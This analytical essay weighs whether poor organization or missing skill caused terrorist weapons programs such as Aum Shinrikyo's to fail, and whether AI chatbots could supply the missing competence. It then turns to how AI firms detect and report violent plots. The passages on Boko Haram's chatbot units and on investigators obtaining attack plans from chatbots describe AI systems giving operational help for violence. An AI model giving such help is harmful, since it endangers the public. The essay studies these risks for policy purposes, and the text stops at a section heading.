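| What went wrong | Most natural label | Why the label is debatable |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders exaggerated progress to please Asahara | Organizational | A leader who knew biology might not have believed them |
| Production went ahead despite failed tests | Organizational | The staff may not have known how to interpret or fix the failure |
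| A virologist ran work on bacteria | Technical | The leadership decided who would run it |
| The cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either agent | Technical | Fear of being traced limited where it looked |
| Contamination ruined batches, and spraying equipment worked badly | Technical | A more patient group might have solved these problems |
| The cult dismantled its facilities in 1990 | Police pressure | The police knew nothing about them, so the leaders misjudged the danger |
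| The cult prepared the Tokyo attack in a hurry | Police pressure | The leaders could have chosen not to attack |

Bleek concludes that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the cult's biological effort fail. Even with a dangerous strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and the crude equipment would still have made few outsiders sick, if any.

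That conclusion makes it hard to identify a single bottleneck. If a group had a hypothetical 1% chance of succeeding at each of three stages, making one stage certain would still leave it only a 1 in 10,000 chance overall. Better managers alone, or a better microbiologist alone, would probably not have saved Aum's biological program.

### One cult, two kinds of weapon

Aum's chemical program had the same leader, money and inner circle as its biological program and faced the same lax police, but it produced a weapon that killed people, first in Matsumoto in 1994 and then in Tokyo. Bad management therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the biological program's failure.

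Danzig's explanation is technical. He argues that growing bacteria takes a feel that comes from hands-on experience, whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Endo was trained in viruses, and Bleek says Endo lacked the tacit knowledge needed to work with bacteria.

The comparison is imperfect because different people worked on the two programs, and the chemists may simply have been better at their jobs. The chemical program also had only limited success. The cult made small quantities of several other chemical agents and tried to assassinate people with some of them, but according to Bleek these attempts failed. Bergen notes in CTC Sentinel that the sarin killed few people considering that Aum released it in a crowded, enclosed space.

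Still, the contrast suggests that poor organization harms some kinds of work more than others. Frightened subordinates who flatter their leader may manage to follow a recipe, but they are much less likely to learn a craft that requires them to fail repeatedly, admit it and work out why.

### Why secrecy is bad for learning

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* makes a similar argument about governments. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former US and Soviet biological weapons programs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that knowledge was the main barrier, and that a program's ability to create knowledge, pass it to the right people and use it depended on organization and management.

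Even excellent scientists needed years to learn weapons work. When the Soviet Union set up a facility called Vector in the 1970s, it hired leading virologists from a nearby university and had experienced weapons scientists train them. The virologists still needed about five years to learn the work. The US program recruited from universities such as Harvard and MIT but had no weapons experts to learn from, and its veterans said it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

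An example from physics shows why written instructions are often insufficient. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire's quality that were so good that Western scientists suspected them of lying. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed that the trick was to grease the thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The British scientists still needed about a year of practice to match the results. Seeing the visitor succeed helped partly because it proved that success was possible, so they kept trying.

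This kind of knowledge can also be spread across a team. At some Soviet facilities no individual knew the whole process, so the expertise lasted only as long as the group stayed together. Recruiting one veteran would not have been enough to reproduce it.

Secrecy makes all this harder. To prevent leaks, managers divide the work into compartments and tell people as little as possible, so someone who is stuck may not know that a colleague nearby has already solved the problem. Managers also favor loyal people over competent ones. Iraq replaced capable scientists in its weapons programs with people the government trusted. In South Africa, a dentist with no background in biological weapons ran one of the facilities because of loyalty to the program's head. Managers who lack the expertise for their jobs have a reason to impose even more secrecy, because it hides their failures.

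Experience with one disease agent transfers poorly to another, so a group that fails with one and switches to a second, as Aum did, has to start learning again from the beginning. Buying equipment does not make up for a lack of expertise. Iraq and Libya both acquired centrifuges for enriching uranium, and inspectors later found them still in their delivery crates because nobody knew how to use them.

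The interviewer raised the good objection that secrecy may not cripple every such program. Dictators and cults may just happen to be bad managers, in which case the next group might be well run. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that secrecy rewards loyalty over competence even where the scientists are good, and that the failed programs had also lacked suitable expertise from the start. The point about secrecy supports the organizational explanation, but the lack of expertise gives considerable support to the technical one.

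### Did governments fail, or did they not care?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as having succeeded in developing biological weapons, and thinks even their success was limited. If dozens of governments tried hard and failed, a terrorist group's chances would look very poor.

However, Cross and Carus explain much the same record differently in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*. They count about two dozen state biological weapons programs since the start of the 20th century. Most had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. They think governments showed little interest mainly because the weapons had little military use, and to a lesser extent because of the stigma attached to them. Some programs existed largely because an influential scientist had lobbied for them, and the weapon's intended use was vague.

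On this account, many programs stayed small because their governments wanted little from them. A project with 80 people and no clear purpose will probably produce nothing even under an excellent manager. The number of failed state programs is therefore weak evidence that management determines whether a program succeeds. Evidence from inside the programs is better, because a lack of government interest cannot explain why Vector's virologists needed five years of training.

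The Soviet case also shows that secrecy does not always make a program fail. According to Cross and Carus, the program employed tens of thousands of people, lasted more than six decades and probably developed effective munitions, while US intelligence grossly underestimated it. Unlike a terrorist group, the Soviet government could build whole institutes and did not have to worry about its own police.

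### The terrorist's dilemma

The political scientist Jacob Shapiro explains in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* why hiding makes it hard for a group to manage its money and members. Leaders need to control how members spend money and whom they attack, because some members waste or pocket the funds and others want more violence than the leaders think useful. But control requires accounts, reports and regular messages, and any of these can lead the police to the group. Leaders who communicate less make the group safer, but they lose control over their members and get less for their money.

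The dilemma gets worse as a project becomes more complicated. Someone who plans to drive a truck into a crowd needs hardly any supervision, but a weapons program may need specialists, premises and years of work. Its leaders have to know whether the specialists are making progress, and each extra report they ask for could reach the wrong people.

Aum fits the theory only partly. It operated openly as a religion, owned its compounds and attracted little interest from the police, so its leaders could meet whenever they liked. Most of the management failures in the inner circle came from flattery and Asahara's impulses, which secrecy did not cause. The panic of 1990 fits the theory much better, because three arrests for an unrelated offense were enough to halt the work. A group under closer surveillance would have to halt its work far more often.

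Shapiro's argument explains why terrorist groups are inefficient, but it does not show that they must fail. Many inefficient groups have killed large numbers of people with bombs and guns.

### Chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria

Al-Qaeda in Iraq and its successor, the Islamic State, had far more experience of killing than Aum. From late 2006 to mid-2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq set off bombs meant to spread chlorine. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network behind them, told Bergen that the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not. US forces meanwhile killed or captured many of those responsible.

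The Islamic State used crude chlorine devices dozens of times and then, between 2015 and 2017, produced mustard agent, a chemical weapon. Its version was weaker than the one armies used in the First World War. Bergen notes in CTC Sentinel that the group had some 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet never built an effective program.

The need for secrecy alone does not easily explain why the Islamic State's chemical program failed, since the group ran the local police in some places and did not have to hide from them there. But it was also fighting a war and might have had little time for a difficult weapon when ordinary explosives worked. The program could have failed because of missing skill, enemy attacks or low priority, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

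Insurgents may also be improving. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, a summary of databases at the University of Maryland, finds that insurgents' use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past 40 years. Bergen, however, sees little difference between al-Qaeda in Iraq's efforts and the Islamic State's. Binder argues that insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorists, and that analysts have wrongly treated the two as the same. At least 122 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks in the main database (43%) took place during an active insurgency.

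### Do groups do better than individuals?

Binder's main database covers 593 plots and attacks from 1990 to 2024 by ideologically motivated people or groups who used or sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It has no minimum death toll, and most entries are far smaller than a mass-casualty attack. The 284 attacks and attempts killed at least 546 people through CBRN effects, about two each on average. Binder finds that the people behind such plots generally lack significant chemical or biological skills.

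A related tally counts 581 attempts to acquire these weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Individuals succeeded in 21 of their 82 attempts, or about 26%. That leaves 242 successes in 499 attempts by groups, or about 48%. These figures deserve less trust than Binder's own because they do not appear in Binder's summary and their origin is hard to trace. However, individuals account for 14% of the cases in both, which suggests that the tally comes from an earlier version of the same database.

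If the tally is right, groups acquire such weapons almost twice as often as individuals. This is some evidence that working with others helps, despite the quarrels and the greater difficulty of keeping secrets. In the same tally, groups get hold of something in nearly half of their recorded attempts, but the typical attack kills very few people, which shows that acquisition is not the main difficulty for a group that wants mass death.

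Small independent cells and unknown attackers account for about a fifth of all cases in Binder's database, so "everyone else" includes more than organized groups. If that share also applies to the tally, about 125 of the 499 attempts did not come from a known formal group. The success rate for formal groups would then be 65% if all 125 failed and 31% if they all succeeded. Both figures are above the individuals' 26%, so formal groups still have the higher rate, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

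The cause of the difference is less clear. Groups may have more money, more scientists or a safe territory, or they may pursue easier weapons. Roughly three-quarters of the cases in Binder's database involve chemicals, a category that includes both common chlorine and nerve agents, which are much harder to produce. The 499 attempts are also far fewer than 499 independent tests of organization, because a few groups account for many of them. China reported 22 cases by a single group in 1998, and Aum and the Islamic State account for large clusters. Nobody knows how many people gave up before anyone noticed them.

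Abandoned plots can provide evidence about motive as well as ability. Binder knows of 32 plots that the attackers abandoned, 12 of which led to a later plot with conventional weapons. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by the Islamic State dropped a plan for a chemical attack, tried and failed to put a bomb on an aircraft, then returned to chemicals before the authorities stopped it. These attackers had enough motive and organization to keep plotting, so difficulty with the weapon plausibly explains at least some of their changes of plan.

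Binder also found evidence against the idea that an attacker needs a team. Twelve individuals carried out attacks that each killed five or more people, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal, not ideological, motives, and Binder knows of only one with an advanced education. A lone actor without much training can evidently kill a dozen or more people with some of these materials. But killing thousands is a different task, and no one in the database has done it.

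### Can anyone separate organization from skill?

The strongest objection to the organizational view is that the best-known groups that failed also lacked technical skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said on Hear This Idea that Aum's biological team had no usable expertise in biology. Bleek credits the cult with some relevant training but agrees that it lacked the right kind. If a group has both bad managers and the wrong scientists, we can't tell from its failure which mattered more.

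A fair test would compare a group with excellent scientists and terrible managers to one with the reverse, but the closest cases are only rough approximations. Aum managed both of its programs badly. Its sarin program had adequate chemistry and killed people, while its biological program had inadequate biology and killed nobody. The early US program was well organized and had outstanding scientists, but they knew nothing about this kind of weapon, and it took about two decades. Vector, which had strong scientists and experienced teachers, took five years.

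Four cases are weak evidence, especially because governments and cults differ in so many other ways. But they are consistent with the idea that skill is necessary and that organization matters largely because it is how a group acquires skill. Good managers find the right people, give them time, let them admit mistakes and have them work alongside someone who already knows the work. If AI could teach the skill more directly, a group might need less of this kind of management.

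Even excellent instruction would not have solved some of Aum's problems. The cult sprayed its toxin even though a test had already shown that it had no effect on mice.

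## Can AI supply the competence that groups and individuals lack?

Some parts of group competence consist mostly of information, which AI can provide, but others depend on how people behave. A chatbot could have explained to Aum's leaders what the healthy mice meant, but they might have ignored the explanation as they ignored the evidence from the mice. The best evidence on what a violent organization gains from AI comes from Nigeria, where former members of a jihadist movement say the movement has used chatbots since about 2023.

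### What Boko Haram did with chatbots

On July 10, 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *"God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI"*, one of the first field studies of how an active terrorist organization uses AI. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeastern Nigeria (HSToday, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*). She conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). The former members included mid-level commanders and technical specialists (ADF Magazine).

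Boko Haram has two rival factions, one aligned with the Islamic State. Former members of both said they had used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

Both factions set up AI units behind the front line. These units questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, trained other users, and managed the accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or the AI unit and received the answers.

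Foreign jihadists did much of the early teaching. Former members of the Islamic State faction described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The rival faction got its training through different contacts. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports that a former commander described one such workshop to Juelich. Dozens of members sat around a big screen while outside instructors showed them how to use the chatbots. Juelich thinks this knowledge spreads through the same routes that armed groups have long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics.

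The factions used AI at every stage of an operation. Beforehand, it helped them identify captured equipment, fix weapons, design explosive devices, plan attacks, arrange logistics and protect their security. During an attack it suggested tactical changes, and afterward it helped them work out what had gone wrong. Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the factions used AI only for conventional operations.

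Former members believed all this had made them better fighters. They described more powerful explosives and better coordinated attacks. One recalled that the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

### How far to believe the interviews

Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and still needed to build trust before people would talk. The 57 interviews came from only 27 people. Repeat interviews help a researcher check whether someone's story stays the same, but they don't add witnesses. The former members were also recalling events from months or years earlier. Some may have exaggerated how advanced their group was, and others may have played down what they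 did themselves.

ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, but Chow reports AI use as recently as mid-2025. If both are right, the most recent information is secondhand.

The accounts of how the factions organized their AI use are more believable than those of what they gained from it. A commander can remember attending a workshop, and members of two rival factions with different trainers independently described similar arrangements. A fighter is much less able to tell whether an attack succeeded because of a chatbot. The former member who credited AI with the bigger explosions also said the group had been studying its bombs, so AI may explain only part of the increase.

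The study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that AI made any otherwise impossible attack possible. Counting attacks would not establish AI's effect either. ISS's *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* reports that the Islamic State faction carried out more than 200 attacks and killed at least 500 people in an offensive that began in early 2025. But it attributes the resurgence to the factions' networks for gathering information, which could have produced much the same result without chatbots.

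### Efficiency or new capability?

Two months before Juelich's study appeared, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argued in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that AI helps terrorists produce propaganda and research targets more efficiently but gives them few new capabilities. They note that terrorists rarely work at the frontiers of knowledge, and that most look for new uses for things that are cheap, reliable and readily available.

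Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian take a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. They think terrorists are capable of adopting technology but do not pioneer it. The September 11 attackers, for example, combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack. Inventing new methods is dangerous for a hunted group because failure wastes scarce resources and may expose its members. They therefore expect AI to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to increase sophisticated attacks dramatically.

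*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that AI lets terrorists carry out large-scale attacks that only states could manage before, and that a group like Aum could do far more damage with AI's help. Juelich's study does not show this, since the factions used AI to improve the kinds of attacks they already carried out.

The clearest disagreement is about how much terrorists use AI. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin cite Thomas Hegghammer, a scholar of jihadism, who observed that jihadists do not appear to be using generative AI, because they have no operational need for it. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated. But Juelich's interviewees, talking about roughly the same period, said members turned to AI whenever they did not understand something.

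On this point I would trust the interviews, despite their flaws, over inferences from what is visible online.

Groups publish their propaganda but have good reason to hide their planning, so outside researchers will miss the planning. Hegghammer could still be right about other jihadists. An insurgent army that fights every week regularly has small problems to ask a chatbot about, while someone planning a single knife attack has hardly any.

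Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin also point out that many places with serious terrorist threats have little internet access. In Chad, only 13% of people were online in 2025. But this may not hold a group back much, because a few connected specialists can answer questions for everyone else, as Boko Haram's arrangements show.

There is less disagreement about new capability than the contrast suggests. An efficiency gain lets a group get the same result with fewer people or less time and money, while a new capability lets it get a result that was previously out of reach. Sending 20 fighters instead of 200 is an efficiency gain if the smaller force does as well. A more powerful bomb is harder to classify. Efficiency gains can also lead to more deaths, because a group that needs half the resources for each attack can carry out twice as many. Byman and Subrahmanian similarly argue that small improvements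 matter when a capable group is already attacking often.

Working faster with AI helps a group make a mass-casualty weapon only if the group already has some chance of succeeding. If each try has a small chance of success, and AI lets the group make three tries in the time one used to take, its overall chance almost triples.

A former fighter interviewed by Juelich, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Terrorists usually stick to old methods, but members who believe this have less reason to, even if it is wrong. It may well be wrong for difficult weapons, and chatbots sometimes make things up. AI could therefore lead a group to attempt an ambitious project that would probably waste its time but might occasionally succeed.

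The two sides also differ over what governments should worry about. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin warn that hypothetical catastrophes distract from likelier threats, and that exaggerated fears of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq. Juelich wants governments to treat terrorists' use of AI as a present threat. These positions are compatible if the present threat is mostly more effective bombings and raids. In his editor's note to Juelich's article, Byman goes further than the study and says that Boko Haram has used AI to become deadlier. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

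### What an adviser can and cannot provide

AI can supply planning more easily than any other part of a group's competence. Juelich cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. But a group still needs people who can carry out the plan. In *The Handler Was the App*, Ingram retells an account from Juelich's study in which a chatbot gave a group member step-by-step advice for assaulting a base. Mechanics then had to adapt the group's motorcycles, and the riders had to practice until they stopped falling.

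AI can also supply expertise, at least the kind that people can put into words. Boko Haram was well placed to use AI because it already had people who worked with weapons and could test the answers. A novice may not notice errors in an answer, or may lack the manual skill to follow a correct one.

AI can supply only part of what coordination requires. It can translate messages, draft schedules and keep track of who is supposed to do what. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats AI-enabled coordination as a route to catastrophic terrorism distinct from help with planning, and suggests that it would be most valuable where conflict has left armed groups fragmented. But a schedule is useful only if people follow it. Boko Haram's AI units sent their advice down an existing chain of command, and fighters acted on it because their commanders told them to.

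AI seems less able to create trust. Plotters need to believe that their partners will not steal the money, lose their nerve or talk to the police, and a chatbot cannot guarantee any of that. AI also gave Boko Haram's leaders a new problem of trust, because they had to decide who could use it. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports that they restricted it to trusted, trained operators to keep oversight. This resembles Shapiro's trade-off between control and secrecy, except that the leaders were controlling access to a chatbot instead of money.

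Discipline also depends mostly on the people involved. Byman and Subrahmanian observe that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and they do not think AI can remove these problems. A chatbot might help somewhat by breaking a long project into manageable steps and encouraging someone who is about to give up, but it cannot calm a frightened person on the day of an attack.

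Judgment includes knowing when to stop, which advice to accept and whether a weapon really works. AI can improve it when leaders want to know the truth, as in Boko Haram's reviews of its failed attacks, a practice Aum neglected. But Aum's members told Asahara what he wanted to hear, and a chatbot that agrees with its user could give a leader the same false reassurance. If only trusted people may question the AI, they can also mislead the leader by leaving out an embarrassing fact or softening the answer before passing it on.

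So AI seems likely to help a reasonably well-run group more than a badly run one. In the toy example, it may raise technical success mostly among groups that were already well enough organized, and do less to increase the number of such groups.

### Could one person do without a group?

This conclusion holds only if an attacker needs a group. Groups are hard to run, and they recruit members partly for skills that AI may be able to provide. If a chatbot could replace the chemist, the engineer and the planner, one person could do the work without having to trust or manage anyone. Fewer people would also know about the plot, which would affect the risk of detection.

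Invented numbers can illustrate how large this effect might be. Suppose a project needs a leader and three specialists, each of whom has an 80% chance of staying until the end. The chance that all three stay is 0.8³, or about 51%. If AI replaces all three, no specialist can quit, so the leader's chance of success almost doubles even if the AI is no better at the work than they were. If AI replaces only one, the chance that the other two stay is 64%, so the leader's chance of success rises by a quarter.

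Working alone also has disadvantages, because group members provide encouragement, money and labor. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of persevering in a group but only a 60% chance alone. The group's chance of holding together is then 90% of 51%, or 46%, compared with 60% for the leader working with AI. This makes the leader with AI about 30% more likely to persevere than the group, rather than almost twice as likely, and the advantage disappears if the project needs physical work that one person cannot do.

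Byman and Subrahmanian say that AI may let smaller actors perform tasks that once required larger organizations, but that it does not replace organizational infrastructure. These claims are compatible because an attack consists of many tasks. AI may take over the research and planning while the attacker still needs money, a place to work and practical experience. In using AI, Boko Haram created new units, trained more specialists and relied on outside helpers rather than replacing people. This is only weak evidence about individuals, however, because an organization that already has thousands of members has little reason to find out how few it could manage with.

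Past chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots give a rough idea of the effect AI might have. In the tally discussed earlier, individuals acquired a weapon in 21 of 82 attempts, and groups in 242 of 499. If AI had raised individuals to the groups' success rate, they would have succeeded about 40 times. That would nearly double the successes by individuals but raise the total for individuals and groups, 263, by only about 7%, because groups made most of the attempts.

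AI's effect could be larger than this, because more individuals might try if they no longer needed partners, and AI might eventually make one person more capable than a typical group. The tally counts any acquisition, however minor, so it is weak evidence about weapons that could kill thousands. It mainly shows that making individuals as capable as past groups would not by itself be a disaster, since those groups were not very capable.

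### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian with extreme anti-natalist views, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him, injured four other people and spread debris over 250 yards (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Officials said it might be the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*). The clinic was closed, and none of its stored embryos were harmed.

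Bartkus's case seems to fit the substitution argument only in part, because he had human help. He belonged to no known organization, and records from an AI chat application show that he researched how to make powerful explosives. But federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state who shared Bartkus's beliefs, with supplying chemicals for the explosives. The two had met in online forums. The Long Beach Post reports that Park stayed at Bartkus's home for about two weeks in early 2025, and that the complaint describes them "running experiments" in the garage. Park arrived three days after the AI research.

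Park died in federal custody weeks after being charged, according to Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*, so no court tested these allegations. If they are true, Bartkus used AI in addition to a human partner, who provided materials, labor and the company of someone who agreed with him. A chatbot could not have replaced any of these. The pair still counts as a lone actor in the sense used here, because no organization directed them. With only two people, they avoided most of the trouble of running a group.

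The case does not show how much the AI helped. Much of the information chatbots give about explosives is already online, and Bartkus might have built the same bomb without one. The outcome also does not show that AI gave him good judgment. A closed clinic was a poor target if he wanted to kill many people, and he failed to destroy the embryos if that was his aim.

Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making an explosive device, according to CSIS. The suspect was linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, so the case does not clearly show AI replacing a group, and the reported use of YouTube makes it hard to tell what ChatGPT added.

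More cases may follow. Broekaert and Webber, cited in Small Wars Journal, found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025. Part of that increase must reflect the general growth in AI use. Showing that AI can replace a group would require a case in which someone working alone finished a project that had previously taken a team. Palm Springs does not qualify, because prosecutors dated Park's purchases and shipments from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

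## How many plotters are caught, and does using AI make them easier to catch?

Nobody knows what share of mass-casualty plots the police stop, so the toy example assumed half. Because plots that never come to light appear in no database, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often plotters talk about their plans and how long they stay free.

Using AI could raise or lower the share of plotters who are caught. A plotter who consults a chatbot instead of an accomplice has one fewer person who could report them to the police, but the company running the chatbot may store the conversation.

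### How often plotters give themselves away

Researchers call it leakage when an attacker reveals plans to others before the attack. Righetti cites three studies of lone actors whose results look inconsistent. Ellis and colleagues found that 21% shared some details of a planned attack, and Schuurman and colleagues found that 26% revealed specific intentions. Hamm and Spaaij's figure was 76%, but they counted any kind of leakage.

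The lower figures are more relevant to stopping attacks, because the police can do little with a vague threat. Righetti infers from them that at most about 75% of lone actors would manage the practical side of an attack, assuming that anyone who reveals specifics will fail. That assumption is too strong, because the listener has to take the remark seriously and report it, and the police have to act in time. With a 26% leakage rate, if half of listeners report what they hear and the police stop half of the reported plots, the police would stop only 6.5% of all plots through leaks. But they may also catch people who never leak, because an attacker who tells nobody can still make a suspicious purchase or alarm a neighbor.

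### Do lone actors really last five years?

*Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) covers federal terrorism cases since 1980, including 264 prevented or completed incidents and 314 people charged. Lone actors stayed free for an average of more than five years after their first preparatory act, compared with about one year for group members.

| | Lone actors | Groups |
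|---|---|---|
| Incidents, prevented or completed | 65 | 199 |
| Recorded preparatory acts | 162 | 1,675 |
| Preparatory acts per incident | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Average time from first preparatory act to arrest | more than 1,900 days | 370 days |

Many of the groups' preparatory acts were meetings, which give the police a chance to infiltrate. Someone working alone has no meetings to attend.

The 1,900 days run until arrest, however, so they can include time after an attack. Smith and colleagues found no difference in how long lone actors and groups spent planning, so much of the lone actors' extra time probably came after their first attack. Lone actors made up 6% of the terrorists. If that share applies to the 314 people charged, about 19 people were responsible for 65 incidents, or more than three each. Ted Kaczynski sent bombs for 17 years before his arrest, and one such person adds more than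 300 days to an average across 19 people.

According to Righetti, 80% of the lone actors lasted more than a year, compared with 50% of the groups, so a few extreme cases do not explain the whole difference. But someone planning a single huge attack needs to stay free only until it happens, and the time to arrest does not show how many people the police catch before they attack.

The data also include only people whom federal prosecutors charged, so they leave out anyone who was never caught and attackers who died in the act. Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2015) caution in *The Emergence of Lone Wolf Terrorism* that there are few studies of lone attackers and that many have methodological problems.

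### What counts of foiled plots leave out

A more direct approach is to compare the plots that police foiled with those that went ahead. Binder's database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots gives a rough upper limit on the share foiled. Of its 593 cases, 284 reached an attack or an attempted attack and 309 did not. The plotters are known to have abandoned 32 of those 309, so the authorities stopped at most 277 before an attempt, or 47% of all cases, and fewer if some plots stalled on their own.

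Even a perfect count of foiled plots could overstate how often the police prevent attacks. Suppose they foil 60 plots while 20 go ahead, for an apparent success rate of 75%. Some of the 60 will be stings, in which an informant or undercover officer poses as an accomplice and may supply a fake weapon. If 40 of the 60 would not have led to attacks even without police intervention, because the plotters depended on that help, the police stopped 20 of the remaining 40 plots, or 50%. Arresting the people in those 40 stings did not prevent 40 attacks, although they may still have been dangerous.

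Other plots are missing because nobody discovered them. A bombing or mass shooting rarely goes unnoticed, so the missing conventional plots are mostly ones that the plotters never finished. But a biological attack that makes nobody ill, such as Aum's with its supposed toxin, may never enter a database unless someone later confesses.

Some people also abandon a plot because they are afraid of getting caught. The police have then prevented an attack without knowing it, so counts of foiled plots leave these cases out.

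The police have to find a plot to stop it, but plotters can be deterred just by expecting to be found. Aum's leaders dismantled their facilities in 1990 when they expected the police to discover their plot. Fear of discovery can even deter someone who is willing to die, since an arrest beforehand would prevent the attack.

The low intent rate may partly reflect fear of arrest. Someone who wants to kill thousands but expects to be caught may never begin, and researchers then won't count them as a would-be attacker. If AI made such people feel safer, more of them might try, even if the police were as good at catching them as before.

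### Would anyone notice a hidden laboratory?

The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed about how well the authorities can detect illicit biological work. Some pointed out that law enforcement has found and closed illegal laboratories. Others said that there is little oversight, and that the authorities found an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, because of a building violation, without knowing it was a biological laboratory.

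The Reedley case shows that a laboratory can escape the people who are supposed to be looking for it. It does not show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other laboratories remain hidden, or how well the police would do against an actual plot, which might produce leakage or other warning signs that an illegal business would not.

Righetti rates avoiding law enforcement as low to medium difficulty for someone making a virus. Many interviewees thought practical obstacles of this kind were much smaller than the scientific ones. If they are right, the police cannot count on noticing the laboratory work and depend heavily on tips from people who know about the plot.

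### Fewer people who could inform

That is a reason to worry about AI replacing members of a group. In the figures from Smith and colleagues, a group commits 8.4 preparatory acts and a lone actor commits 2.5. If each act had a 5% chance of exposing the plot, which is an invented number, the group would have a 35% chance of being exposed and the lone actor a 12% chance. If AI allowed one person to do a group's work with a lone actor's exposure, the share of plots that escape detection would rise from 65% to 88%, or by about a third.

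The real change could be smaller, because the number of preparatory acts would probably fall only part of the way from 8.4 to 2.5. A difficult weapon takes more preparation than a typical lone attack, and AI cannot remove every step that someone might notice.

AI could also make stings less effective. A plotter who lacks a skill has to look for someone who can help, and that person may turn out to be an informant. If a chatbot can give the same help, the plotter has less reason to approach strangers.

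### When the confidant is a company's chatbot

Most people use AI through a company's website or app, so the company can examine what they type. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems look for signs of planned violence and trained reviewers read the flagged conversations in context. OpenAI investigates the most serious cases further and notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

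This safeguard can work even when a chatbot fails to refuse. Federal investigators posing as ordinary users got attack plans from four chatbots, according to *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026). A real plotter who received such help would also have left the company a record of the request.

Some people tell a chatbot about plans that could put them in prison. *US Man Who Told ChatGPT of Murder Plan Arrested After OpenAI Report* (Park Ji-eun, 2026) describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. He recorded her hobbies and the places she often went. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which alerted the local authorities. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

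Anthropic has made similar reports. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who had allegedly threatened in a conversation with Claude to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (Radar Digital) covers a man in South Korea who threatened Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic gave his messages and data to the FBI, and the police who visited him found no dangerous materials.

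As with stings, some of the people police confront because of these reports would never have hurt anyone, so not every report should be counted as a prevented attack. The Florida analyst had told ChatGPT that he owned guns, but his lawyer later said that he did not.

According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI did not break the figure down by outcome or place, or give one for an earlier quarter (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). We therefore cannot tell from the total how many of the people referred were dangerous, or how many dangerous people OpenAI missed. The company plans to publish its first regular report on the subject in early 2027.

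The known cases also involve open threats of violence, which are fairly easy to recognize. Someone developing a biological weapon might spend months asking technical questions and never mention killing anyone. OpenAI's standard for calling the police is poorly suited to an attack that is still a year away, because it requires the threat to be imminent. The company could ban the user for seeking help with a weapon, but the police would not learn of the plot from the ban alone.

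### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

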